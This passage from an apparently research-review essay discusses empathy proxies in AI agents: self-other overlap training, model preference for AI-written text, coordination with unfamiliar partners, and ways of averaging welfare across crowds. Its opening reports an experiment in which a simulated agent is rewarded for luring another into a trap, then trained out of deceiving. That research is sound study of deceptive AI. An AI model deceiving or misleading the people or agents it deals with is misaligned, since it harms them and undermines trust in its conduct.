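
In an experiment with small simulated agents, overlap seems to have reduced deception in a way that has even less to do with welfare. One agent knew which of two landmarks was the goal, and another followed it. Carauleanu and colleagues first rewarded the leader for luring the follower to the wrong landmark, which trapped it. They then trained the leader to have similar activations whether or not the follower was in view, with an extra term to preserve its earlier movements. After this training, the leader behaved much like one that had never had a reason to deceive. In an online discussion of the method, Carauleanu explained that the training encourages an agent to act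 similarly whether or not it sees another agent. Acting as if it were alone keeps an agent from luring others into a trap, but doesn't lead it to help them escape one.

Carauleanu and colleagues suggest extending the training to preferences, so that a model represents its own and the user's in similar ways. This could go wrong because the loss is symmetric. Suppose the model's preference is 1 on some scale and the user's is 0. The loss falls to zero if both are represented as 0, which means the model has adopted the user's preference, as the designers want. It also falls to zero if both are represented as 1, which means the model represents the user as sharing its own preference, the same mistake the robot makes about the cat and the socket.

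### Which self to overlap with

Kuhn and colleagues object that overlap training rests mainly on intuition and depends on accurately identifying the model's representations of itself and others. In a story about burglars, the word "you" may evoke a character who may have little to do with whatever guides the model in actual use. If so, making the model represent Bob more like that character would leave its treatment of real users unchanged.

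Part of the researchers' answer is that the method doesn't require finding these representations by hand. AE Studio's *Self-Other Overlap* argues for changing as little as possible between the prompts, ideally just the words that refer to the self or the other, and leaving the rest to training. It concedes that getting those words to trigger the appropriate self-model is an open problem. The December paper proposes more varied wordings and using the labels that mark the assistant's and the user's parts of a conversation, since the assistant is the role a chatbot normally plays. Those labels are a more plausible place to look than a burglar story, but the paper does not test them.

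Later work makes the problem look partly tractable. *When Models Examine Themselves* (2026) found a direction in a model's activations that separates prompts about its own processing from prompts about other things, such as what happens when water freezes. On 40 new prompts, the two groups' average scores were more than four standard deviations apart. Pushing the model along this direction while it was writing code or recipes produced almost no introspective language. But overlap training needs to separate the model from Bob, and a question about Bob's feelings might score like either group of prompts.

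An AI system may also have more than one self to simulate. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) gave models different ideas of what they were, such as a set of weights or a single running instance, and what they identified with changed accordingly. It also asked them whether they would approve of replacing the current deployment with an identical one. A model that sees no loss in this is poorly equipped to judge from its own case what a person loses by dying. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models associate their own name with good things more than they do a rival model's name, and that this preference depends partly on which model the prompt identifies them as. If a sentence in the prompt can change whom a model counts as itself, training may have to cover many such sentences.

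Too much overlap between self and other can also cause problems. *Mine or Yours?* (2026) gave two copies of one model private cards with different priorities for choosing a delivery plan, such as speed or reliability, and linked the copies through their internal memory. It examined cases in which a copy claimed its partner's details as its own. An assistant that made this mistake with a user might report the user's priority as its own, or plan around its own priority while believing it was serving the user's.

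### A taste for model-written text

Overlap training tries to bring a model's view of people closer to its view of itself. Experiments on how models choose between texts suggest that the two views are some distance apart before such training. In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) took 109 products from a shopping site and had language models write new advertisements from the same facts. Other models then saw the human and machine-written advertisements for each product and had to recommend one. In most cases they chose the product with GPT-4's advertisement more than 80% of the time, while human research assistants preferred GPT-4's version 28% of the time.

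The comparison with human choices matters because models might simply write better advertisements. That explanation looks weak for products but is hard to rule out for scientific papers, since people also chose GPT-4's abstracts 60% of the time. Laurito and colleagues call that result inconclusive.

The version published in 2025 used five models, each as both writer and chooser, and added 250 film summaries. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) rebuilt its results from 21,828 valid choices. Every model chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time, compared with 36% for people. Żatuchin then estimated the models' extra preference for their own writing at 1.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). The test would very probably have detected an effect of 5 points, so any preference for a model's own text is small compared with the five models'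 shared preference for model-written text.

Some of the individual figures are shaky, because models often choose by position. One Llama model took whichever product came first 92% of the time in one comparison, while GPT-3.5 took the first film summary only 11% of the time in another. Each pair appeared in both orders, so these habits mostly hide a preference. In an example from Laurito and colleagues, a model that picks the first option 80% of the time, and otherwise picks machine-written text 90% of the time, has a measured preference of only

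$$0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.58$$

Favouring AI prose is different from favouring AI parties, and in the one experiment here that labelled passages by author, models favoured those labelled as human. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) had models choose between literary passages by people and by AI. Without labels, they chose the AI passage 49.5% of the time. This fell to 41.0% when the passage was correctly attributed to an award-winning AI, and rose to 60.6% when the labels were swapped so that it appeared to be human. The nearly even split without labels also suggests that models' preference for AI prose depends on the kind of text.

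These experiments suggest how a model could misjudge people's welfare, though none of them asked a model to judge it. Suppose a housing office uses a language model to rank complaints by urgency. One tenant has a chatbot write the complaint, and another with the same boiler fault writes three misspelt lines. If the preference for model-written text extends to judgements of need, the office will fix the first tenant's boiler sooner. Each complaint is a display of the tenant's condition, and the model may read one kind of display better than another, as a helper may when a partner's display works differently from its own.

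### Whether models judge people by themselves

The clearest sign of self-projection comes from vision. *Cognitively-Inspired Tokens Overcome Egocentric Bias in Multimodal Models* (2026) tested whether models that take in both pictures and text could work out how a scene looks to a figure inside it. The models were biased towards their own view, and giving them tokens that encode which way things in the scene are facing helped them overcome this. But the result concerns where things are, and provides little evidence about whether a model assumes that people want what it wants.

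The nearest evidence about preferences concerns a different mistake. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) reports four studies in which models drew the wrong lessons from human behaviour. Choosing two dollars over one yen, for example, doesn't show whether someone prefers dollars as a currency, because two dollars are worth far more. Models still imitated such choices as though they revealed a preference. A robot would make the same mistake if it left a lamp on for a moth because the moth flew towards it. The models also kept imitating a biased choice after the text had explicitly described it as a bias.

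If models did project their own choices onto people, they would probably err consistently toward trusting people too much. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models are highly rational overall and more inclined to cooperate than people are. A model that expected people to be as cooperative as itself might advise someone to lend money to an unreliable cousin.

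The choices between advertisements could supply a direct test. An experimenter would ask a model which advertisement it prefers, then ask it to predict how many people prefer each one, and fit

$$\text{prediction} = (1-k)\times\text{people's actual choice} + k\times\text{model's own choice}$$

Suppose the model chooses GPT-4's text 90% of the time and people choose it 36% of the time. If the model predicts 36% for people, $k = 0$, or no projection; if it predicts 90%, $k = 1$, or full projection; and 63% is halfway between. A model with no information about people might also predict about 50%, so the test would need many items, including some that people like more than the model does. The experiments on model-written text measured both kinds of choice but did not collect the models' predictions of people's choices.

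### What a model can learn from human writing

There is a good argument that language models are better placed than robots to understand people. To predict the next line of a widow's letter, a model has to represent a lot about how bereavement affects someone. People also wrote most of the sentences from which it learned the word "I", so when it simulates itself in someone's place, the simulated self may be largely human. The simulation would take into account things a robot couldn't learn from monitoring its own battery, such as that having someone else do the shopping doesn't end grief and that being laughed at can hurt for years.

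*Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) compared how models and people judge which two of three things are most alike. Models trained on more text tended to agree with people more, though the correlation was modest (0.33). Training to follow instructions also increased agreement, but training on images made no detectable difference. This suggests that text alone can give a model a fairly human sense of similarity. However, a model can know that grief is more like loneliness than like hunger even if neither grief nor loneliness is bad for the model itself.

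The proxy needs the second kind of knowledge. The walkway robot has lost reward by falling, but a language model has only read thousands of descriptions of falls, none of which reduced its reward. Its training first rewards predicting text, then usually rewards answers that people rate highly or that pass a test. If a designer used the resulting value function to score a widow's situation in a conversation, a high score would predict a good rating. A widow who thanked the chatbot but kept crying could therefore score higher than one who felt better but complained about its tone.

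A defender could reply that models sometimes report experiences of their own, but even a sincere report wouldn't show that the model finds the same things good and bad as people do. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) found such reports when prompts kept a model's attention on its own processing, and almost none when the prompts merely introduced ideas about consciousness. It argues that the reports aren't just role-play, because the internal features that control them also affect how truthfully the model answers factual questions.

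Other evidence suggests that models' descriptions of themselves are a poor guide to how they work. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) compared models' answers to personality questionnaires with their behaviour in tasks on risk, honesty and flattery, and found that the two did not match. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) concludes that models' self-descriptions are generic. Training models to simulate their own answers only slightly improved the score for how well their self-descriptions matched their dispositions, from 0.18 to 0.19 for a Llama model and from 0.13 to 0.20 for a Qwen model.

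A self-description assembled from human writing could be wrong about the model and still roughly right about a human reader, which may help the model judge people. But that accuracy would come from what people have written about themselves, not from the model's own reward. In this respect, the model is more like the volunteers who had read that a needle wouldn't hurt certain patients than like a robot that has fallen off a ledge.

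A designer could draw on this knowledge by asking a language model how a person is likely to be faring and using the answer instead of the self-referenced estimate. For adults who write about their lives, this seems more promising than simulation from a robot's own rewards. The model could still make the mistakes described above, such as giving too much weight to fluent complaints and inferring preferences from behaviour that doesn't show them. A care robot could combine the two sources, using its own body to judge how dangerous the stairs are and a language model to recognise that the patient at the top of them has just lost her husband.

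## Partners not met in training

Agents that train together settle on private habits, and these can spoil a first meeting between two agents that would each do very well with their usual partner. For example, a care robot that has worked with the same nurse for a year may do badly with a new nurse, even if both nurses are good at the job and want the same things for the patient. The robot and the first nurse will have settled on habits the new nurse doesn't know, such as which of them goes through a door first.

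### Two buttons

Suppose two agents each press a left or a right button without seeing the other's choice. If they press the same button, each gets a reward of 1; otherwise neither gets anything. At first both press at random. By chance, one agent soon presses left slightly more often, say 52% of the time. Pressing left now gives its partner an average reward of 0.52, and pressing right only 0.48, so the partner shifts towards left, which makes left better still for the first agent. Before long both always press left. In a second training run, another pair happens to press right more often early on, and learns to always press right.

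Each pair now earns 1 every time. But an agent from one pair never matches an agent from the other, so together they earn 0. Two untrained agents pressing at random would earn 0.5 on average.

Training agents with copies of themselves, or with partners that learn alongside them, is called self-play. Cross-play pairs up agents from separate training runs. If $J(A_1, B_2)$ is the expected return when the first agent of pair $A$ plays with the second agent of pair $B$, then the two scores, as Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define them, are

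$$\text{SP}(A) = J(A_1, A_2), \qquad \text{XP}(A,B) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(J(A_1,B_2) + J(B_1,A_2)\big)$$

Zero-shot coordination is the problem of doing well with a stranger at the first meeting. In the button game, agents score 1 in self-play and 0 in cross-play, and the gap measures how much they rely on private conventions.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, found a partial solution. Suppose there is a third button, which pays 0.9 to each agent if both press it. Agents trained by self-play learn to ignore it, because 1 is more than 0.9. Strangers should press it, because it is the only button that stands out, and guessing between the other two earns 0.5 on average. Other-Play finds this answer by training an agent with a partner whose labels get shuffled:

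$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi\, \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\big]$$

Here $\phi$ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, such as swapping left and right. An agent that always presses left now matches its partner only half the time, while the third button works every time. The designer has to specify which relabellings leave the game unchanged.

Concern for the partner doesn't help the agent choose between the buttons. An agent that gave its partner's reward as much weight as its own would still press left, because in its experience pressing left is best for both of them.

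The empathy experiments probably produced conventions like this too. In Escape Room, the lever game that Mohamed and colleagues used, the same three of the five agents pulled the lever in every episode. If one of these three swapped places with an agent from another run that always stands at the door, and both kept to their habits, the first group would have only two agents at the lever, one too few to open the door. It would lose 2 on every step instead of earning 17 per episode.

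### How much agents lose with strangers

In a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked* that researchers use as a standard test, two cooks share a kitchen and both get the same reward for each soup they deliver. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, had 60 people play with one of three kinds of agent. Two kinds had trained only with other agents, and the third had trained with a simple model that imitated recorded human play. The third kind earned significantly more overall, doing better than the others in three of the five kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two.

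The failures looked much like those with the buttons. In one kitchen, the self-play agents had learned to use only the top pot, so they stood waiting for soup from it while the person filled the bottom one. Carroll and colleagues say such agents do poorly because they in effect expect the other player to be like themselves, which is a bad model of a person. The people partly made up for this by learning the agents' habits as they played.

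Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own, and give each other hints. Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each method and paired them up. One self-play agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but its new partner took it to mean "play your second card". *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) later tested a method that avoids such conventions altogether, and also paired its agents with Clone Bot, a program that imitates human players.

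| Game and training method | With its training partner | With agents from other runs | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two players, self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | – |
| Two players, Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 | – |
| Two players, Other-Play plus practice at judging which cards are playable | 24.06 | 22.07 | – |
| Three players, Other-Play | 23.98 | 17.36 | 12.18 |
| Three players, Off-Belief Learning | 20.52 | 20.41 | 13.10 |

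The last row suggests that cross-play can overstate how well an agent will do with unfamiliar partners, because agents from another run are still fairly similar to it. Off-Belief Learning loses almost nothing when its agents play with agents from another run, but it loses over a third of its score with Clone Bot. Hu and colleagues saw a similar drop when 20 members of a board game club played one game with each of two bots. The self-play bot had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point, but it averaged 9.15 with people. The Other-Play bot averaged 15.75 with people.

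Changing the details of the training code doesn't seem to make agents worse at playing with each other. Wolski and colleagues trained 176 agents with 22 versions of Other-Play, which differed in details such as the learning rate schedule and the type of network. They kept the 11 versions whose agents played well with the partners they trained with. Cross-play scores averaged 4.89 within a version and 4.85 between versions, which is not a meaningful difference. But all the versions used the same basic method and game, so the result doesn't cover partners that learned in some other way.

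Recent work mostly tries to prepare agents for new partners by training them with many. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that such training often fails to generalise reliably to unseen partners. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) varied the environment as well as the partners. In one of its games, which is close to the button game, two agents on a grid get a reward only if both go to the same one of two goal squares. Agents that had practised with themselves on many layouts coped well with new layouts but did worse with new partners. When both the layout and the partner were new, they earned about half as much as agents that had practised on many layouts with many partners.

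Zhang and colleagues also had 73 people play Overcooked with six kinds of agent in two kitchens. The agents with both sorts of practice scored highest, and people rated them the most adaptable and the least frustrating. These agents had trained with six partners, each saved at several stages of its own training, so they had practiced with both clumsy and skilled cooks. During play, they estimated a new partner's skill and acted on that estimate. With a skilled partner, an agent put its onion into the nearest pot and relied on the partner to add another. With a clumsy one, it finished filling a different pot so that at least one soup would cook.

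It is harder to say how well any of this predicts results with people in general. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) describes simulated partners with human-like limits on perception and movement. Agents trained with them did no worse when the researchers changed how they generated the test partners, while agents from two established methods did. The researchers did not test whether people would rank the agents in the same order, but they plan to.

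### Wrong about the partner's next move, or about its welfare

In Hanabi and Overcooked, both players receive the same reward, so a result that is good for an agent is also good for its partner. The agent can fail only by mispredicting what the partner will do. An agent with an empathy proxy can also misjudge whether the result is good for the partner, and either mistake can occur without the other.

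Suppose a robot starts cooking with a new partner, Ana, who is happy with any soup. The robot correctly scores a finished soup as good for her, but it wrongly predicts which pot she will use. It trained with cooks who use the top pot, so it waits there while she fills the bottom one, and neither pot has enough in it by dinner time.

Suppose Ana dislikes onions and only picks up tomatoes. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a similar case, in which an agent trained with varied partners spoils a person's plan to make tomato soup. All its training partners had made onion soup, which takes fewer moves. The robot could make the same mistake even after watching Ana long enough to predict every step she takes. If it scores soup by its own reward, onion soup is just as good and quicker to make, so it drops an onion into her pot, and better prediction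 would only help it do so before she arrives.

A benchmark for the second mistake would need partners with rewards of their own. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced such a benchmark, with over 80 test scenarios that include versions of Clean Up and Commons Harvest. Agents can practise in the game beforehand, but most scenarios then place them with a background population they have never met. In some scenarios the unfamiliar agents are a minority, and in others the tested agents are the visitors. Melting Pot also draws each tested agent independently, so a group that relies on a fixed division of labour, like the lever-pullers in Escape Room, would do badly.

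Leibo and colleagues found that agents trained to maximise everyone's total reward often did worse with partners they hadn't met in training than agents trained to maximise their own. This is discouraging for benevolent agents, because even perfect knowledge of others' rewards during training didn't prepare them for new partners. One possible reason is that such agents learn to leave some jobs to particular training partners.

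But Melting Pot's main score is the average return of the tested agents only, so an agent could score well by robbing the strangers. Leibo and colleagues propose the strangers' own return as a secondary measure, which could show how trained agents might affect people. *Beyond the high score* (2025) reports that a later contest also used the tested agents' average return as its score. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes a similar contest for agents built on language models. That contest used unseen background players, some of whom offered no chance to cooperate.

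### Which partners the empathic agents met

The empathy studies have the opposite weakness. Most measure how the other party fares, but that party is one the agent has trained with.

Mohamed and colleagues used eight "held-out seeds", numbers that fix the random choices in a training run. These produced eight fresh training runs, which guard against settings that succeeded only by luck during tuning. Within each run, every agent played with the same partners from start to finish, and its final score comes from the last stretch of training, so the scores don't measure how agents do with partners they haven't met. The researchers could measure that with a cross-play test, mixing agents from the eight finished runs with no further training.

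The best candidate for an exception is LASE, a method from Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*. A LASE agent gives part of its own reward to others, according to how much each has helped it. It compares the value $Q$ of what everyone has just done with the value it expected, given its prediction of what partner $j$ would do:

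$$w_{ij} = \frac{Q_i(o_i, a) - \sum_{a'_j} \hat{\pi}(a'_j)\, Q_i(o_i, (a_{-j}, a'_j))}{(N-1)\,(Q_{\max} - Q_{\min})}$$

Here $a$ is the set of actions taken, $a_{-j}$ is everyone's action except $j$'s, and $Q_{\max}$ and $Q_{\min}$ are the values if $j$ had done the best or worst thing for the agent. Suppose that in a group of four, $j$ cleans the river, which is worth 10 to the agent, while loafing would have been worth 4. If the agent thought the two equally likely, it expected 7, and it gives $j$ (10 − 7)/(3 × 6), or one sixth, of its reward. The share rises to one third if the agent was certain that $j$ would loaf, and falls to zero if it was certain that $j$ would clean.

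Kong and colleagues put a LASE agent into a river-cleaning game with three scripted agents. The LASE agent gave more to one that always cleaned than to one that always went for apples. The main text doesn't state whether the LASE agent had trained with these three. In another test, three selfish learners trained alongside a LASE agent for 30,000 episodes, and its gifts led one of them to start cleaning.

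LASE would work poorly with a newcomer because its network takes each partner's identity number as an input, so a stranger would have to use a familiar partner's number. It also measures how useful a partner is to the agent rather than how well the partner is doing. Because LASE's gifts depend on its predictions, an agent that mispredicts a stranger will also misjudge what the stranger deserves.

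| Method | Partners in training | Partners when scored | How the others' welfare was measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathic DQN | A cat or a person that acts at random | The same | Harms to the cat; the person's reward from batteries |
| Self-referenced preferences | Other learners in the same run | The same learners | Each agent's actual return |
| EMOTE | Agents trained earlier, with fixed behaviour | The same agents | Doors opened for them; harms to them |
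| LASE | Other learners in the same run | The same learners, and three scripted agents | Actual rewards and gifts |

Some partners in the empathy studies also give an agent little to predict. An agent could not form a convention with the random cat that Bussmann and colleagues used, or with Yoshida and Man's waiting Partner. These experiments reasonably test whether an agent will consider another's interests, but a new partner of the same kind would hardly have behaved differently.

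### Using the proxy with a newcomer

A proxy based on the agent's own reward seems to have an advantage with strangers, because it needs no data about them. By contrast, *EMOTE*, which learns to translate another agent's situation into the learner's own terms, needs a new network for each agent it models. Bussmann and colleagues suggest using their method as a first guess when an agent meets a new kind of party. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that an agent could start from its own reward model and correct it by watching what others do.

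How long the first guess stays useful depends on how far it is off. Suppose the robot's own reward for some event differs from the newcomer's by $g$. Suppose it can also get noisy readings of the newcomer's reward, with a typical error of $\sigma$ each. The average of $n$ readings has an expected squared error of $\sigma^2/n$, and the proxy's is always $g^2$. The proxy is therefore the better guide while

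$$n < \frac{\sigma^2}{g^2}$$

With $\sigma = 2$ and a gap of 0.5, it takes 16 readings to match the proxy. If the newcomer is an identical robot, the gap is 0 and no number of readings is enough. A frightened cat at a wall socket gets −1 where the robot gets 1, so the gap is 2 and a single reading is as good as the proxy. The proxy is therefore most useful when newcomers resemble the robot and the robot has to act before it has seen much of them. The readings may also be biased, since they usually come from behaviour, which doesn't by itself determine what a party wants.

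This advantage is smaller than it looks, partly because the agents in these experiments don't use the proxy when they meet someone. Bussmann and colleagues' robot uses the swapped view only during training, and afterwards takes the action that its network rates highest. Mohamed and colleagues' agents also act on their own observations once training is over. Both therefore meet a newcomer with habits that the proxy helped to form with other partners. To apply the proxy to the newcomer, an agent has to keep learning, or work out the likely results of each action and score them on the spot, which requires predicting the newcomer's moves.

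The value function can also bring conventions into the estimate of welfare. Just before the buttons are pressed, the left-pressing agent values its position at 1, because its old partner always pressed left. With an agent from the other pair, the position is worth 0 to both of them. The left-pressing agent's reward model is still correct, since it scores a match at 1 and a mismatch at 0. In Clean Up, an agent that trained with reliable cleaners might judge that a newcomer beside the apple trees has good prospects, even though nobody in the new group cleans the river. A proxy that scores only present rewards should therefore remain more accurate after a change of partners than one that includes expected future rewards.

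The proxy is most fairly compared with another method that doesn't rely on a model of one particular partner. Zhang and colleagues' agents had no earlier data about the people they met, but still estimated each person's skill within a game. A designer could try the same with welfare by training an agent in simulation with many kinds of party whose rewards the simulator reveals. Such an agent might learn that most parties that walk away from sockets dislike them. If nine of the ten kinds of party it meets dislike sockets, the average of those ten is a much better first guess about the eleventh than the robot's own reward, which is a sample of one. The designer can't do this for parties that nobody knows how to simulate properly, such as mice, and the robot may then have only its own case to go on.

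### A test with held-out partners

An experiment could settle much of this by changing one thing about the partner at a time. In Clean Up, for example, the learner would train with an ordinary group and then meet these newcomers, each trained beforehand until it was good at getting what it wants and then kept fixed:

| Newcomer | What is different about it |
|---|---|
| Same kind, from another run | Only its habits |
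| New body | It moves at half speed |
| New goal | It earns 1 per step beside the river and loses 1 for each apple it walks into |
| New view | It sees 15 by 15 squares instead of the whole map |

The first newcomer is the control, because it shows how much conventions cost when everything else matches. The main measure would be the newcomer's actual return $R$, which Melting Pot's secondary score already provides for. To put the results on one scale, the experimenter would compare the proxy with a selfish learner and with a true-reward learner, which receives the newcomer's actual rewards:

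$$\text{score} = \frac{R_{\text{proxy}} - R_{\text{selfish}}}{R_{\text{true}} - R_{\text{selfish}}}$$

If a newcomer gets 40 with the selfish learner, 100 with the true-reward learner and 85 with the proxy learner, the score is (85 − 40)/(100 − 40) = 0.75. If it gets only 28 with the proxy learner, the score is −0.2, and the newcomer would have been better off if the learner had ignored it.

All the learners would have to keep learning during the test or plan each move. Otherwise, neither the estimates nor the true rewards could affect how they treat the newcomer. The true-reward learner would also need settings that make it act on what it is told, which the settings in the unequal-apple test did not do.

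The experimenter should also record how often each learner predicts the newcomer's next move, and how closely its estimates follow the newcomer's actual rewards. If a learner scores low, good predictions with bad estimates would suggest a mistake about welfare, as with Ana's tomato soup, while the reverse would suggest that the problem is a convention, as with the two pots. Adding a learner that models the newcomer from 1, 10 or 100 episodes of its behaviour would show roughly how many episodes such a model needs to outperform the proxy.

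The earlier small-window experiment suggests that the new view will damage a proxy with look-ahead more than one without. The new goal should do the most damage to both, because a learner that values apples would leave plenty of them for the newcomer that loses 1 by walking into them. If the score stayed close to the control's for the new body and the new view but fell below zero for the new goal, a designer could reasonably leave the proxy on for a visiting delivery robot of another make and switch it off for the cat.

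## Many parties and distant parties

A delivery robot crossing a busy square meets dozens of strangers at once, so it needs a rule for combining its estimates of how they are faring. Empathic DQN, a program by Bussmann and colleagues, has no such rule because it estimates only how the closest other agent is faring. A robot built this way could harm the second-closest person without lowering its score. It could also raise its score by moving next to someone comfortable, since the estimate would then switch to that person. Bussmann and colleagues suggest replacing the single estimate with the average over all other agents, or with the lowest estimate, which would make the robot focus on whoever is suffering most.

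### Average, sum or minimum

Suppose an act gives the robot a gain of 1, and the robot gives the others' combined welfare the same weight as its own. The table shows the robot's total score for the act under two rules.

| What the act costs | Number of others | Score with the average | Score with the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One party loses 10 | 4 | −1.5 | −9 |
| One party loses 10 | 20 | 0.5 | −9 |
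| Every party loses 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Every party loses 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Every party loses 0.5 | 20 | 0.5 | −9 |

A robot that averages people's losses refuses to take 10 from one person in a group of four, but takes it in a group of twenty. The sixteen extra people neither gain nor lose anything, but their presence makes the victim's loss count for less. The same robot will take 0.5 from each person in a group of any size, while a robot that adds up the losses refuses if the group has three or more people.

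Summing has its own drawback. As the group grows, the robot's task soon stops mattering. In a crowd of 1,000, a robot that sums rewards would give up 10 units of its own reward to bring each person slightly more than 0.01, so a delivery robot might never deliver anything. Averaging avoids this, and it also keeps a weight tuned in a group of five on roughly the same scale in a group of ten. Mohamed and colleagues average over the other agents in all their reported results.

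If the robot uses the minimum, its choice depends on whether anyone is already badly off. If everyone has 20, taking 10 from one person lowers the minimum from 20 to 10, so the robot refuses in a group of any size. But if someone in the crowd has 5, the robot can take 10 from a person who has 20 without changing the minimum. A larger crowd is more likely to include someone that badly off. An act that takes 0.5 from everyone lowers the minimum by only 0.5, so the robot does it, just as it would with the average.

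Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues let the designer give each party its own weight, which they call a caring coefficient. If $\bar V_i(s')$ is the value that the agent expects party $i$ to get from the state in which the agent leaves the world, then the agent's bonus for finishing its task there is one of

$$\gamma \sum_i \alpha_i \bar V_i(s') \qquad\text{or}\qquad \gamma \min_i \alpha_i \bar V_i(s')$$

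In one illustration, three agents want to reach an exit, and they lose 1 for each step they take. The shortest path crosses a garden belonging to agent 2, who loses 20 whenever someone walks through it. If agent 1 gives agent 2 no weight, it walks through the garden. With a weight of 1, it goes around. With a weight of 10, it also builds a fence, losing 50 and forcing agent 3 to take the longer path too. Stopping one crossing is worth 20 times the weight to agent 1, so the fence becomes worthwhile at a weight a little above 2.5, depending on the length of agent 3's detour. Agent 3 is worse off because agent 1 cares more about agent 2, even though agent 1 still cares about agent 3 as much as about itself.

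They also describe agents that take turns with a doll and have to leave it somewhere for the next one. An agent that goes by the average leaves the doll near most of the others, while one that goes by the worst case leaves it as close as possible to whoever is furthest away. Suppose four agents enter at one end of a ten-square corridor and a fifth enters at the other. An agent going by the average leaves the doll beside the four, and the agents walk ten squares in total. An agent going by the worst case leaves it in the middle, so each agent walks five squares, for a total of 25.

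In the version with the minimum, increasing a party's weight can have an unintended effect: if the party's value is positive, the party looks better off. If two parties have values of 10 and 8 and the designer doubles the second party's weight, the agent compares 10 with 16 and attends to the first party. In the games that Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues use, values are mostly negative because every step carries a penalty, so a larger weight works as intended.

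### What happened as groups grew

Mohamed and colleagues ran Escape Room, the lever game, with groups of two to twelve agents, tuning the settings separately for each size. The benevolent learners with estimates in the policy update reached the best possible total with two agents. They reached 69% of it with three agents, 93% with five, 82% with seven, 69% with ten and 0% with twelve. Mohamed and colleagues attribute the shortfall to dilution, because the policy update averages the scores of the other agents. Each of those agents makes up a quarter of the average in a group of five but only an eleventh in a group of twelve.

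Dilution may not be the whole explanation, because a pull that opens the door helps about half the group at either size. If everyone who isn't pulling stands at the door, the average gain to the others is 10 × 2/4 = 5 with five agents and 10 × 6/11 ≈ 5.5 with twelve. But a pull opens the door only if enough others pull at the same time. If each agent pulls 10% of the time, one agent's pull decides whether the door opens in about 5% of cases with five agents and about 0.25% with twelve. Agents in a large group therefore rarely see a pull help anyone.

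The inequality-averse learners with estimates in the reward reached the best possible total at every size from three to twelve. This version also averages over the other agents, so averaging alone can't explain why the benevolent learners failed. Inequality-averse learners with true rewards did much worse in larger groups, earning only 3.8 out of a possible 45 with ten agents. Mohamed and colleagues tried sixteen self-referenced variants, and with five or more agents, only two or three came within 10% of the best total, so a setting that works in a small group may fail in a larger one.

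In Clean Up, the river-cleaning game, the total harvest shows no sign that the learners' benevolence is diluted. The table gives the number of apples the agents gathered, with the poorest agent's share in brackets.

| Learner | 3 agents | 5 agents | 7 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent, estimates in the policy update | 768 (173) | 1,286 (83) | 1,953 (34) |
| Benevolent, true rewards | 1,010 (0) | 1,530 (0) | 2,609 (0) |
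| Inequality-averse, estimates and look-ahead in the reward | 664 (160) | 1,353 (252) | 1,006 (100) |
| Inequality-averse, true rewards | 820 (216) | 964 (96) | 345 (11) |

The benevolent learners with estimates gathered slightly more apples per agent in the largest group, but their poorest agent fell from 173 apples to 34. With seven agents, the two poorest did 86% of the cleaning and got 5% of the apples. An agent that considers only the group's average has no reason to avoid this inequality, since an apple counts the same whoever eats it, and two neglected agents are a smaller part of a larger group.

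In Commons Harvest, the game with the beam, nearly every learner with a social preference collapsed in groups of nine. The inequality-averse learners with estimates and look-ahead ended with a total of −5,735, and those with true rewards ended with −12,818. Only the beam can produce totals that low. Since the learners with true rewards did worse, bad estimates are unlikely to be the main cause.

The method also takes more computation as the group grows. Each agent runs its own reward model and value function on every agent's experience, so the number of evaluations per step grows with the square of the group size, from 25 with five agents to 144 with twelve and a million with a thousand. A single robot among 1,000 people would need only about 1,000 evaluations per step, because only the robot would be running the method. The computation is therefore more of an obstacle to training large groups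 than to putting one such robot in a crowd.

### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

When a robot judges many parties at once, the combined effect of its mistakes depends on whether those mistakes are independent. Suppose each estimate is off by a random amount, typically 1, and is as likely to be too high as too low. Over $N$ parties, many of these errors cancel, and the total is typically off by $\sqrt{N}$. If the robot also overrates every party by 0.1, because it likes something that they don't, those errors never cancel and add $0.1N$ to the total.

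| Parties | Typical total of the independent errors | Total of the shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 |

With one party, the shared error is hardly noticeable, but with 10,000 parties it is ten times as large as the combined independent errors. If the robot averages over the parties, the combined independent errors shrink to 0.01, while the shared error stays at 0.1.

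A robot that simulates others using its own reward function tends to make correlated errors, because it applies the same function to everyone. In a mixed crowd, it may overestimate some parties' rewards and underestimate others', so the errors partly cancel. The worst case is a large crowd of strangers who resemble one another but not the robot, because the errors are then likely to add up.

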